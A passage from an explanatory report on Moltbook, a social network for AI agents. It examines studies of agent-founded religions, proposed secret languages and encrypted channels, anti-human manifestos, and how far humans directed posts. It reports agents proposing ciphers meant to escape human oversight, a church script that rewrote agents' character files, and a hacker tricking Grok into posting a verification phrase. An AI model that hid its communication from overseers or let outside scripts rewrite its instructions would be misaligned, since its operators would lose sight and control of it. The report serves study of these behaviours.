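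In a thread from Chen and colleagues' smaller study, an agent explained smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as databases with permissions. One reply called this a "solid abstraction". In another, an agent said it treated outside services in general as databases that require a login. The comparison might help an agent plan a task, but any large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about smart contracts.

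Agents could probably learn more from the CISPA example of a technology post. It reports that Moltbook was rejecting comments sent with a key that worked for posts, and suggests a fix. No model would already have known this, and an agent with the same error could stop checking its own key and wait for a repair. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) lists other practical things that agents shared, including security practices, memory designs and reusable workflows.

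A post of 6 February advised "stressed agents" to schedule a ten-minute session each morning in which a small model repeats a Buddhist mantra 108 times. One commenter posted the same promotional link four times, among copied compliments that called the idea brilliant. Running a minor job in a separate session on a cheaper model is a useful technique, but the mantra makes no sense as rest, because a model does nothing between sessions anyway and the extra session costs money.

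Copied compliments were common. Dube and colleagues classed 62 percent of 2.8 million comments as having little substance. That figure is too high, because it includes every comment their software did not recognize as English. Among the English comments the share is 56 percent, all from topics in which most comments were near-duplicates of one another. Chen and colleagues read 138 comments from five threads and judged them more favorably. They coded 22 percent as approval, 18 percent as building on the post, 12 percent as applying it and 19 percent as spam. They counted "Saving this to my local learnings" as applying the post, which would be significant if the agent did save it.

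In the larger study, the agents posted about nine statements for every post with a question in its title, although the questions drew more comments on average.

### What the collections miss

No collection of Moltbook posts is complete, and some are far from complete. Chen and colleagues downloaded 236,104 posts in mid-February, when Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million on its front page. Most of the missing posts were probably token commands, but this can't be confirmed from their data. Dube and colleagues found 361,605 posts from nearly the same weeks by searching the 100 largest submolts, so they missed posts in thousands of small ones. Ayan obtained about 93 percent of the posts that Moltbook reported but only about 79 percent of the comments, because the site returned only about 100 comments per request.

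The record of the first days is also uncertain. altsoph dates a download of about 24,000 posts to 30 January, but Jiang and colleagues count only about 8,000 by the end of that day. altsoph complained that the list had many duplicates and that the site was down half the time. Either problem could have distorted the count, and the date may also be wrong.

Labels from language models need checking, and the quality of the checks varies greatly. GPT-5.2 did well on the CISPA sample as a whole, but 381 random posts would include only about five on politics and five that were malicious, so the finding that 40 percent of political posts were safe rests on labels that hardly anyone has verified. Dube and colleagues gave Claude a short label and ten keywords for each topic, had it judge whether the topic was about AI itself, and applied the answer to every post in the topic. This method classified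 21 percent of posts as agents discussing themselves. When three of the researchers read 200 posts, their majority view matched the assigned label only 35 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

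## Where did the religion, the secret language and the manifestos come from?

### The Church of Molt

At 20:40 UTC on 29 January, the forum's second day, an agent account announced that the Church of Molt was open and that "63 Prophet seats remain." Li, who traced the forum's famous themes to their origins, found no earlier post about the religion. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* names the founder as an agent called Memeothy. The first 64 members became Prophets, and Memeothy was the first of them, which left 63 seats. Prophets could write verses of scripture, some of them about the Claw, a sort of divine lobster.

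The Common Reader's *Moltbook* lists the church's five tenets: memory is sacred, the shell is mutable, agents should serve without subservience, the heartbeat is prayer, and context is consciousness. At least three refer to parts of an OpenClaw agent: its memory files, its heartbeat timer, and its context, which is the text the model can read at one time. Whoever wrote the tenets knew the software, but that could be a model with OpenClaw's files in its prompt or any operator who had installed the program.

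Memeothy's operator, who goes by rk online, said that the agent had founded the religion "while I slept" and described the church as "self organizing". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubted it. Agents had announced many religions that weekend and dropped nearly all of them. He suspected that a human was behind the few that survived, or that their agents had a standing prompt to keep going. Part of his argument was that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete only about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, which is long enough to write a religion's manifesto but not to build a following.

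The time of the first post slightly weakens rk's story. It was midday or afternoon in the United States and evening in most of Europe, so rk was probably awake unless rk lives in East Asia or keeps odd hours. But the scripture and the recruits could have come overnight, and rk could have been awake without being involved. The chat log between rk and the agent would settle the question.

Some writers credit another agent, RenBot. Hyde (2026), in *Prophet bots*, writes that RenBot started the religion, and Koetsier, in *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism, On An Agent-Only Social Network*, names it as the author of the religion's holy text, the Book of Molt. The text includes three rituals, 32 verses and an origin story in which an agent's context window cracks and its identity scatters. In it, RenBot calls the religion "a practical myth". RenBot also announced that it had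 "accepted the mantle" of Shellbreaker, which sounds like taking up a post in an existing church. Most likely Memeothy started the church and RenBot wrote a book for it. If the two had separate operators and neither operator suggested the book, this would be a fairly rare case of one agent building on another's idea.

An agent became a prophet of the church by running a script from the church's website. The script rewrote the agent's SOUL.md, the file describing its character, to say that the agent was awakened and had joined the congregation, and to list the tenets. A convert would then read the tenets each time it woke, and would probably go on mentioning the church until somebody changed the file. This may be why the religion outlasted its rivals, since keeping converts wouldn't require any further effort from rk or anything like belief from the agents. By June the church claimed 1,061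 adherents on its website, when Moltbook was claiming about 2.9 million registered agents.

### A private language and private rooms

News coverage confused a proposal for a language that humans could not read with another for encrypted channels where agents could write to one another in ordinary English. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), by Fortune's AI editor, collects some of the results, including reports that bots were discussing private channels "spontaneously".

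Much of the alarm came from three screenshots. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, looked into all three. He wrote, in comments reprinted by 9to5Mac, that two "were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps" and the third was "a post that doesn't exist". Reason (2026) says only that the third may never have existed. The post could also have been deleted, though screenshots are very easy to fake. Stewart's debunking is more credible because his employer has little reason to play down evidence of machines plotting.

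A post's connection to a marketer doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote it. The best-known campaigner for encrypted messages was the agent Eudaemon_0, which also posted that "the humans are screenshotting us" while insisting that it had nothing to hide. Scott Alexander found on Astral Codex Ten that Eudaemon_0's operator had built the messaging app it recommended. He called this a story of excessive loyalty rather than rebellion, perhaps with some direct control by the operator. An agent that helps its operator with a messaging app may have the project in its files and chat history, so encrypted messaging for agents would be an obvious subject for a post on an agent forum, even if the operator never asked it to write about that.

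MIT Technology Review found that a person pretending to be a bot wrote at least one of the posts, according to Business Today (2026). The post, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had shared, called for private spaces and complained that agents "perform for a public audience" whenever they coordinate. It may be one of the posts that Stewart had already traced, so the two findings shouldn't count as independent.

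The Verge's report, *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026), covers Stewart's findings about the promotional accounts and an experiment by the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly. On X, O'Reilly tricked xAI's chatbot, Grok, into posting a Moltbook verification phrase, which gave him a verified Moltbook account in Grok's name. He suspected that humans had scripted many of the viral posts, but he had not investigated this and thought the share was "close to impossible to measure". Stewart told the Verge that AI scheming is a real concern but that Moltbook was "not a very clean experiment" for studying it, because humans can direct their agents with prompts.

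The fakes and advertisements were a small part of what agents wrote on the subject. In *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), a paper from an AI ethics conference, Beltoft, Brach and colleagues analyzed more than 500 Moltbook posts that proposed new languages. Some of the languages were meant to save tokens, which cost operators money, and others to escape human oversight. A prominent example is Symbiotica, a cipher made of glyphs with hidden strings of bits, which came from an agent with two personas called Wib&Wob. Given the double persona, the agent's operator probably likes inventing things. Two marketers could not easily account for 500 posts, so the idea had some wider appeal to the models or their operators, though we can't tell which from the number alone.

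*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), a paper on safety in groups of agents, describes how other agents answered one of these proposals. An agent had complained that English was wordy and ambiguous and used too many tokens, and had offered a compressed code instead. Two agents, Strykes and Rumi_FoxMiko, replied at once as if they were machines agreeing on a protocol. The paper concludes that the code became a "local consensus standard" within a few exchanges. But the two agents may simply have been imitating the post, since a model that reads a post in a strange format will often answer in that format. Better evidence of a shared language would be agents using the code weeks later to tell one another something they then acted on.

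Kahn compares the scare to one in 2017, when researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. The training rewarded good deals and gave the bots no reason to stick to English, so they drifted into a shorthand, such as "i i can i i i everything else". The researchers changed the settings to get bots that could bargain with people, but newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in fright.

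The models on Moltbook could not drift in this way, because they had finished training and posting on the forum didn't change them. To keep using a code, agents would have had to write it down in their files and look it up. Dhruv Batra, one of the 2017 researchers, pointed out to Kahn that the press coverage of his experiment was surely in the models' training text. A model that proposes a secret language may be repeating an old news story about bots that had one.

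### Manifestos against humans

The first anti-human post in Li's collection dates from 01:01 UTC on 30 January. By the weekend, the New York Post had run a headline about bots "plotting humanity's downfall", according to Reason.

At least one such plot was posted on a person's instructions. Daily Dot reported that an X user called KookCapitalLLC published screenshots on Sunday 1 February showing how they had directed a bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". This shows how easily an operator could get a manifesto, but not how the others came about.

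Many operators may have given vaguer orders. Alexander searched X for people who had revealed their Moltbook prompts and found three, plus an agent that discussed its own prompt in a post. Most of the prompts were variations on "go viral" or "post something provocative". Four is a tiny sample, and people who had dictated a post word for word had more reason to keep quiet. Still, a model told to be provocative on a forum for AI has few better options than threatening humanity, so it could choose that subject without the operator suggesting it.

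The threats attracted little organized support. An agent called ClaudeAlliance came closest to a revolt when it proposed a strike on 1 March, in which agents would switch to open-source models for 24 hours. By the time Alexander wrote about it, two other agents had offered to join.

### Tracing each theme to its first post

Li used the same method to try to trace the origins of six themes. For each one, Li searched the posts and comments up to 10 February for a list of keywords and took the earliest match as the origin. Li then checked how regularly that post's author published, since an agent on a timer should post at even intervals and human intervention should make the intervals uneven. Finally, Li compared how common the theme was before and after a security breach that took the forum offline. Moltbook reset every agent's key during the shutdown, so Li expected themes that depended on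 human effort to fade afterward.

| Theme | First author's timing | Share before (%) | Share after (%) | Fall | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2 | 4.0 | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Church of Molt | Irregular | 0.51 | 0.18 | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | – | – | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human posts | Mixed | 0.43 | 0.06 | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
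| "My human" | Unknown | 17.2 | 4.4 | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret language | Unknown | 0.75 | 0.48 | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concludes that the episodes behind the headlines were mostly human performances. The lack of autonomous first authors is weak evidence for this, because Li could classify the first author for only four themes, and only 15.3 percent of all classifiable accounts were regular enough to count as autonomous. Four classifiable accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51 percent of the time (0.847 to the fourth power).

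The verdicts also depend heavily on the before-and-after comparison. Li counts a theme as human-seeded if its first author posted irregularly or if its share fell more than twofold. An earlier version of the study, which Complex quotes, traced three of the six themes to accounts that posted irregularly. The later version adds the anti-human posts because their share fell, bringing the number of human-seeded themes to four.

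A theme's share might also fall for several other reasons, one being that the forum filled up with other posts. In Li's data, strongly promotional posts rose from 20 to 28 percent after the restart, and Ayan found that commands for creating cryptocurrency peaked on 9 February. Yet the share of posts with Li's cryptocurrency keywords fell 2.5-fold, nearly the same drop as for consciousness. Crypto promoters clearly hadn't left, so a fall of this size can't show that the people promoting a theme have left. Chen and colleagues removed spam before counting and found almost no change in the share of reflective posts through mid-February.

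Anti-human posts declined most steeply, but there were few of them to begin with. They made up 0.43 percent of the posts that Jiang and colleagues collected from before 1 February, which is fewer than 200. After the restart they made up 0.06 percent, which would be roughly a hundred posts over a week. This change could have happened because a few operators got bored or never renewed their agents' keys. Regular accounts disappeared too. Of 629 that looked autonomous in the first part of the study, 474 posted nothing later.

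Li's figure also seems to leave out the biggest anti-human campaign on the forum. Hackerclaw's "No more humans" posts made up about ten percent of everything Jiang and colleagues collected. The slogan contains none of Li's keywords, which include "anti-human", "obsolete" and "humans are", and Moltbook may have deleted many of the posts before Li downloaded them. Including the posts would make the fall much steeper, but mainly because one spammer stopped posting.

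Other keywords are too broad. The consciousness list includes "existence" and "awareness", so it would match a post about security awareness. The secret-language list includes "AI-to-AI" and "communicating in", so much of that theme's modest decline may be unrelated to secrecy.

Li's dates for the shutdown are also inconsistent. Li says it lasted 44 hours but dates it from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. Elsewhere Li says the forum went offline on 1 February, and a start at 17:35 that day would fit the 44 hours almost exactly. If that is right, the "before" figures are missing the forum's last full day before the shutdown.

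Even with perfect keywords and dates, the first post on a theme may not have caused the later ones. The first post on consciousness appeared at 19:25 UTC on 28 January, when the forum had at most 39 posts, and compared error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thinks it was too sophisticated for an untrained system and suggests that a human carefully composed it, but the agents ran on trained models, which write such comparisons easily. Agents that never saw this post could have written thousands of the later ones on consciousness. The church is easier to trace, because its name and its 64 seats are so specific that later posts about it very probably go back to one source.

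Li found that, on average, 91 percent of the keyword matches for these themes were in posts rather than comments, although the collection contains about twice as many comments as posts. This counts against the idea that agents talked one another into a religion or a revolt. It isn't conclusive, because an agent can agree with a manifesto without repeating its keywords.

### What models write about when nobody picks the subject

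The evidence that the models themselves were the source is strongest for the claims of consciousness. Dominus wrote that it couldn't tell whether it was experiencing or "simulating experiencing". Another well-known agent, Pith, described being moved to a different model, Kimi, which it found "sharper, faster" and more literal. As a simple check, described in the first Astral Codex Ten article, Alexander asked his own copy of Claude to take part in the forum. It wrote comments much like the other agents', including one that connected the gap between sessions to the files it was debugging for him. We know that Alexander didn't dictate the comments, but his agent had read other agents' posts and could have been imitating them.

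Anthropic had seen similar behavior in models that weren't on a forum. The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, describes conversations in which two copies of Claude could talk freely. In 90 to 100 percent of them, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By thirty turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with spiritual language, Sanskrit or emoji, and sometimes with near-empty messages.

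This can happen even when agents have a job to do. Alexander cites another Anthropic experiment, in which an agent called Cash supervised Claudius, an agent that ran a vending machine. The staff sometimes woke to find that the two had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

Moltbook differed from these experiments because most comments got no reply and few exchanges came near thirty turns. But Anthropic's copies began discussing consciousness early, and an agent on Moltbook also had a feed in which others were already discussing it. Kahn observed that each such post enters the prompt of every agent that reads it and leads to more of the same. So the consciousness posts would probably have appeared even if no operator had asked for them, whatever Li found about the origin of the first one.

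The same tendency could explain Emergence, the Church of Molt's main rival, whose posts were full of vague language about awakening. Alexander notes that chatbots had already produced many similar faiths in long conversations with people. But one agent, TokhyAgent, promoted Emergence in hundreds of posts, which suggests it had a standing instruction to do so.

It explains the manifestos less well. Anthropic's copies were warm and grateful to each other, and nothing in their conversations resembles a plan to overthrow humanity. Science fiction in the training text and operators who wanted something provocative are more likely sources. The copies also almost never mentioned supernatural beings, so the Claw probably owes more to OpenClaw's lobster mascot, which either a model or a person could have turned into a god.

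## How much of the posting was directed by humans?

Most posts on the forum were probably written by an AI after a human had guided the topic with a prompt. Harlan Stewart, who had traced the private-language screenshots, told Fortune that this was "some kind of middle thing" between the bot and human authorship that people argued over in the famous posts. Human guidance ranged from ordering a manifesto to choosing a cheerful personality for an agent in January and never checking on it again.

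### Degrees of direction

A person directs a post most fully by writing it and sending it by hand from an agent account. With a little less effort, an operator can tell an agent to write a post on a given subject. An operator can also describe the agent's character in SOUL.md, leave the agent on its timer, and find out later what it published. An operator gives the least direction by accepting the default files and letting the agent decide whether to post and what about.

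A post is human-directed if a human wrote it or told the agent to post it. An operator who writes an agent's character influences everything the agent posts but doesn't choose any particular post.

Some posts are hard to classify as either directed by humans or autonomous. The Star's *What do AI chatbots discuss among themselves?* (2026) is an interview with EveMolty, an agent that Eve Washington built to live on Moltbook and document how it worked. After three days there, EveMolty described its task as finding out "which parts are theater versus real coordination" so that Washington would have something to write about. Washington had chosen the subject and purpose, but the article notes that the words are EveMolty's own. A standing assignment like this can lead to hundreds of posts on a subject that a human picked, without any human seeing them in advance.

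*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the character file matters by running thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. A scheduled job woke each agent about 400 times, or about every 25 minutes, and nobody ordered individual posts. Five of the agents used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same files except for SOUL.md, the character file.

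Agents with different character files wrote very differently. Oracle, which was instructed in its file to speak rarely but with certainty, averaged 9 words per post or comment, while Explainer averaged 261 and an agent with the default file averaged 92. Contrarian used about 33 phrases of disagreement per hundred sentences, three times as many as the default agent. When the researchers kept the default character and changed the model instead, the averages ranged only from 92 to 216 words.

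The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because the message that woke these agents included the instruction to "engage per your SOUL.md personality". OpenClaw's default heartbeat message has no such instruction. The researchers also tried each character on only one agent. Still, an operator clearly can strongly influence an agent's posts without telling it to write any of them.

### Posting by hand

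In early February, Wired journalist Reece Rogers got onto Moltbook as a human by copying the commands that agents use to post. He found it pretty easy with ChatGPT's help, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*.

Until Moltbook closed a security hole, a stranger could post from virtually any account with a simple request, or alter existing posts, according to BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity*. So even if an operator truthfully denied ordering a post, the agent might not have written it.

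Rogers showed that a human could post, but one reporter's visit doesn't establish how many others did. The volume of posting gives a rough limit on how much people could have posted by hand. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a later study, found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, an average of one every 3.4 minutes. About 13 percent of the accounts that posted did so on all 15 days. The study describes this as consistent with substantial automation, but it didn't check that the accounts were non-human. A person wouldn't type posts at that rate for two weeks, but could publish them with a short script that doesn't use a language model.

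The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies manipulation on social media, examined about 47,000 posts from the forum's first three days. Li reports that it judged attribution between humans and AI to be "fundamentally ambiguous", because people could influence posts through several channels that the site's design couldn't block. Dhruv Batra, the former Facebook researcher, also said in Fortune (2026) that it was unclear how much prompting was behind specific posts.

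Li thought the institute had given up too early, and that the times of the posts could separate the two groups.

### Li's timing test

The test relies on the same idea that Li used in tracing the famous themes, that an agent on a timer posts at fairly even intervals and a person's prompting disturbs them. To measure how uneven the gaps between an account's posts were, Li used the coefficient of variation:

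coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Suppose an account leaves gaps of 4, 4.1, 3.9 and 4 hours between its posts. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. Another account leaves gaps of 0.2, 9, 1, 14 and 0.5 hours. Its mean gap is 4.94 hours, but its standard deviation is 5.59 hours, so its coefficient is about 1.13. Dividing by the mean makes fast and slow accounts comparable. An account that posts every hour and one that posts every day at noon both score close to zero.

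Li applied this test to 226,938 posts from the forum's first two weeks. The test excludes comments, since an agent may answer another agent at any time, and it drops gaps of less than a second because the posts are probably duplicates. It also requires at least five posts per account, and 9,838 accounts had that many.

| Coefficient of variation | Accounts | Share (%) | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
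| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9 | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4 | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9 | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8 | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9 | Human-influenced |

Of the accounts tested, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which counts as autonomous, and 54.8 percent scored above 1.0, which counts as human-influenced. Li's collection has 55,932 authors, and 82 percent of them had posted too little to be tested, so 54.8 percent is not the share of the whole forum that humans controlled. Among all authors, about 3 percent count as autonomous and 10 percent as human-influenced, and the rest are unclassified.

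The percentages also depend a lot on the method. Li's earlier version, dated 7 February, required only three posts and covered fewer days. It put 26.5 percent of accounts below 0.5 and 36.8 percent above 1.0. In the version dated five days later, the human-influenced share was 18 points higher. Li attributes the change to leaving out comments and to watching for longer, since some accounts that look regular over a few days turn out to be irregular over two weeks. This explanation is reasonable, but it suggests that a month of data would change the percentages again.

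### The shutdown as a check on the test

Li had no list of accounts known to be human-directed or running alone, so Li could not directly measure how often the test was wrong. Li instead used the security shutdown in the forum's first week as an indirect check. Moltbook had reset every agent's key, and Li reasoned that operators who were actively prompting their agents would notice and reconnect them quickly, while unattended agents would stay disconnected until someone remembered to reconnect them.

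Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li calls this result the primary validation of the method.

But the paper also reports the opposite in a separate analysis of short periods, where regular accounts made up 9.2 percent of active authors just before the shutdown and 47.9 percent in the three days after it. Li's explanation is that heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed posting before the humans did. Human-directed accounts can't have come back both before and after the others. It is also hard to see how an agent could have avoided reconfiguration if its key no longer worked. Li treats both results as support for the test, so it isn't clear what result would have counted against it.

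The comparison figure of 36.9 percent is also a problem because it comes from the earlier version. In the full data, 54.8 percent of accounts are irregular, so the early returners would still stand out, but by much less.

Li gives two starting dates for the shutdown, 31 January and 1 February, but neither fits the surviving posts. Lewis, whose archive has exact times, cites posts from 1 February and places the last item by an agent called void_watcher at 00:51 UTC on 2 February. Li's own figures include 101 comments on 2 February by four accounts that later flooded the forum. Moltbook must therefore have been accepting posts during part of the period when Li says it was closed, whichever starting date is used.

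The most serious problem may be that a long shutdown leaves a long gap in the record of every account that posted both before and after it, which can raise the coefficient of variation. For example, an agent might post exactly every four hours for two days, be cut off for 44 hours, and then resume the same schedule for two more days. It would have 24 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44. The mean gap would be 5.6 hours, the standard deviation 7.8 hours, and the coefficient 1.4, so the test would label this regular agent as human-influenced.

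Li describes removing gaps of under a second but doesn't mention removing the long gap left by the shutdown. If that gap stayed in, the 87.7 percent figure means very little. Accounts that posted within hours of the restart had often been active before the shutdown, so the gap would have made them score as irregular whoever was running them. Including the gap would also explain the contradiction, because an analysis that starts on 3 February leaves it out and would find many of the same accounts regular. Li has published the code, so someone could check this fairly quickly.

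### When the other signs disagree

Li compared the timing with two other possible signs of human involvement. One was wording, such as promotional language or a report that a task was done. The other was the operator's account on X, since an account with no followers may exist only to register agents.

In the earlier version, both signs agreed weakly with the timing. Operators with no followers on X ran 18.3 percent of the most regular accounts and 28.5 percent of the most irregular ones. The agreement disappeared in the later version, where Li found a Cramér's V of 0.04 for both signs, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The result could easily be chance.

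Li's interpretation is that timing, wording and ownership measure different aspects of human influence. An operator can, for example, have an agent advertise a cryptocurrency on a strict schedule. Li is right, but this means that regular posting is evidence only of a timer. It doesn't show who chose the subject, which is most of what readers wanted to know.

Part of the trouble could be that the wording measure got worse. Li writes that ratings by a language model were unavailable for the larger collection, which left only keyword matching. But according to the methods section, a model rated all 226,938 posts, so one of these statements is wrong. Li also notes that the work took under three weeks and relied heavily on AI coding tools, and that errors may remain. The test was a clever idea, especially for work done so quickly, but the method can't support a figure as precise as 54.8 percent.

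### Comments less than a second apart

Lewis accepts the part of the test that takes strong regularity as a sign of a machine, because no human is likely to post on the exact minute of every half-hour, day and night, for a week. But she doesn't think irregularity proves that there was a human. An agent may post off schedule because another agent mentioned it, or because Moltbook rejected a request and the agent tried again later. It may also miss a post because the operator shut the laptop or ran out of paid tokens, or it may wake on time and not post.

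Her own method is to look for gaps between comments that are too short for a person. Dominus, which posted its long comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, is a mild case. The agent Eudaemon_0, which campaigned for encrypted messaging, published comments of 704 and 763 characters within a thousandth of a second of each other. It posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly half of them within five seconds of the one before. For Ronin, an agent that wrote mostly about building software, 225 of 521 gaps were under five seconds.

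Speed alone shows only that software sent the text, since a person could write twenty comments and have a script post them all at once. Lewis describes a case that is harder to explain this way. On 31 January, three agents commented on Moltspeak, a language that void_watcher had invented. About three minutes later, void_watcher answered all three within 1.1 seconds. Each reply dealt with what that agent had said, and one conceded a flaw in the language and sketched a repair. Nobody could have prepared the replies before the comments existed, and only a very fast typist could have written all three in three minutes and then released them together, so a language model almost certainly wrote them.

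void_watcher may not have been acting alone, since its operator could have typed "answer the comments" and got the same three replies. Of its 34 posts and comments in the archive, 32 fall within 8.3 hours. Lewis compares this pattern to a scheduler that starts, runs a burst of activity and stops, but it would also fit a person staying up late to try out a new agent. She says that her cases rule out human puppeteering. They do rule out a person typing the words, but not a person asking the agent to write them.

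The two methods probably give opposite results for the Dominus account. Li attributes the forum's first post about consciousness, which compared error correction in several fields, to careful human composition, partly because its author posted irregularly. Lewis, who finds a machine behind Dominus, cites a post from that account titled "Error Correction is Everywhere - Pattern Recognition Across Domains", which is very likely the same post.

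Both could be right, because Li looked only at posts and Lewis's evidence comes from comments. The operator may have asked for a post now and then while a timer triggered the replies. Dominus wrote that it had spent its "cron cycle" reading the forum, and cron is a standard program for running jobs on a schedule. It also wrote that its human tells it to "figure it out" when it asks for direction. Timestamps can't show whether an agent that posts after hearing this is obeying an order.

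### How irregular is an agent on a timer?

Lewis's remark that an agent can wake and post nothing turns out to matter a great deal. The following calculation is neither hers nor Li's. Suppose an agent wakes at perfectly even intervals and, each time, posts with probability p, regardless of what it did before. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. The coefficient of variation is the second divided by the first:

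coefficient of variation = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts every time it wakes (p = 1) scores 0. One that posts on one wake-up in five scores √0.8, or about 0.89, near the top of Li's unclear band, even if it wakes at perfectly regular intervals and no human is involved. To pass the test for autonomy, an agent has to score below 0.5, which means posting on more than three wake-ups in four. Moltbook's instructions let agents read, vote or comment without posting, and OpenClaw gives them a standard reply for when nothing needs doing. An agent that often used these options would fail the test.

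The formula's result never exceeds 1, so over a long record skipped visits can't explain the accounts in the two highest bands. This supports Li in one respect, because something else must have made those accounts' gaps uneven, and human prompting is an obvious candidate. But there are other candidates, as these examples show. The last three rows use the same definition as before and assume that nothing else disturbs the schedule.

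| Account | Who decides on each post | Coefficient | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script that publishes a person's text every hour | Human | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent that posts on every four-hour visit | Agent | 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent on a laptop that sleeps overnight, posting at 9:00, 13:00 and 17:00 | Agent | 0.71 | Unclear |
| An agent that posts on one visit in five | Agent | 0.89 | Unclear |
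| An agent that posts three times, a minute apart, on every four-hour visit | Agent | 1.40 | Human-influenced |

The case in the first row is plausible. Li describes a group of 156 posts about "CLAW Mint" as technical discussion, with 64 percent of them from accounts with regular timing. Judging by Ayan's study of the token commands, these posts probably came from scripts asking for cryptocurrency, which would have made the forum look more autonomous than it was. Token commands became very common in February, so they may also explain some of the rise in accounts with regular timing after the restart.

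The regular accounts also posted suspiciously often. Their median was 11.3 posts a day, or about one every two hours. An agent that followed Moltbook's four-hour rule and posted once per visit would post only six times a day. Many of these accounts must have been running on a different schedule, which their operators presumably set. Some were no doubt agents with a shorter timer, and some may not have been run by agents at all.

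Scripts can also end up in the highest band. Li found 118 posts with a version of the slogan "No more humans", all from accounts with very irregular timing. The posts look like part of the campaign in which Hackerclaw published thousands of near-identical messages seconds apart. A program that posts in bursts hours apart has extremely uneven gaps between posts. Li's label happens to be right in this case, because a person must have started the program, but the program produced the uneven timing.

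### The range the evidence allows

The evidence allows the share of active accounts whose posts were mostly human-directed to be anything from a small minority to a clear majority. Li's 54.8 percent could be too high, because some irregular accounts may have been agents running on laptops, or too low, because operators could have dictated the posts of any number of regular accounts and of the many accounts that posted fewer than five times.

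People certainly wrote some posts by hand, but these were probably a small share of the total, since one script or one busy agent could outproduce hundreds of people. They may have been a larger share of the posts that became famous, because a person hoping for attention would write something that others were likely to screenshot. Software composed and sent a great many comments. The biggest unknown is how often an operator had asked for them, and this is what Li and Lewis mostly disagree about.

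If writing an agent's character counts as direction, humans directed nearly all the agents' posts to some degree. Wilson and colleagues' experiment shows that this influence can be strong. But many operators had accepted the default files, so their agents' characters were often written by OpenClaw's developers, who didn't know about the posts.

The range could be narrowed by checking Li's test against accounts where it is already known whether a human directed the posts, which is the check the test most needs. Wilson and colleagues have thirteen such accounts. Their agents posted on a public forum for a week on a fixed schedule, with nobody ordering individual posts. Calculating the coefficient for each one would take an afternoon and would show how often the test mistakes an unattended agent for a person. No statistic can show whether a human directed a single post, such as the opening of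 the Church of Molt. To establish that, the operator would have to publish the agent's log, including whatever the operator typed just before the post appeared.

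## Did the agents hold conversations and influence one another?

Suppose agent A publishes a post on Moltbook, and B, C and D each comment on it. A answers B, and B answers A. A and B have had a short conversation, because each wrote with the other's words in its prompt, while C and D have only reacted to a post. Researchers looked for conversation on the forum by counting replies to comments, measuring how long threads went on, and checking whether agents wrote back to those who had written to them.

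One agent influences another if the second writes something different because of what it read from the first. This can happen without any reply, as when an agent copies a routine from a post it never comments on. Two agents can also have a long exchange without influencing each other, if both write what they would have written anyway. The agent void_watcher seems to have conversed a little and been influenced a little. It answered three comments on its invented language and, in one reply, conceded a flaw.

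### Most comments got no answer

The example thread has five comments. The three that reply directly to the post have a depth of 1, A's reply to B has a depth of 2, and B's reply to A has a depth of 3. The average depth is therefore 1.6. Three of the five comments, or 60 percent, get no reply.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, calculated the same figures for 115,031 comments from the forum's first three and a half days. The average depth was 1.07, and 93.5 percent of comments received no reply, a figure the press had already reported. In contrast, 94.6 percent of posts drew at least one comment. No thread went deeper than 5, whereas Reddit threads commonly reach 10 or more in active discussions.

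Holtz also sorted the threads by shape. About 40 percent had fewer than five comments. Another 36 percent were wide and shallow, with at least half of the comments replying directly to the post and none deeper than a depth of 2. Only 5 percent were deep chains, with few direct replies and a depth of 4 or more. Even 5 percent is probably too high, because that many deep chains would push the average depth above 1.07.

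Studies of longer periods found much the same. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covered nine days and found that 88.8 percent of comments replied directly to a post. Li found a share of 93.8 percent over two weeks. *Form Without Function* followed the forum for 40 days and found that 85.6 percent of commented threads had only direct replies to the post. Its crawler missed some nested comments, so the true share is probably a little lower.

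These percentages mostly describe small threads. The median thread in *Form Without Function* had two commenters, which leaves little room for discussion. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only 13 percent of threads with 25 to 99 comments in the forum's first eight months were completely flat, and that a typical one reached a depth of 3. But threads with more comments were hardly any deeper, so long exchanges were rare even in busy threads.

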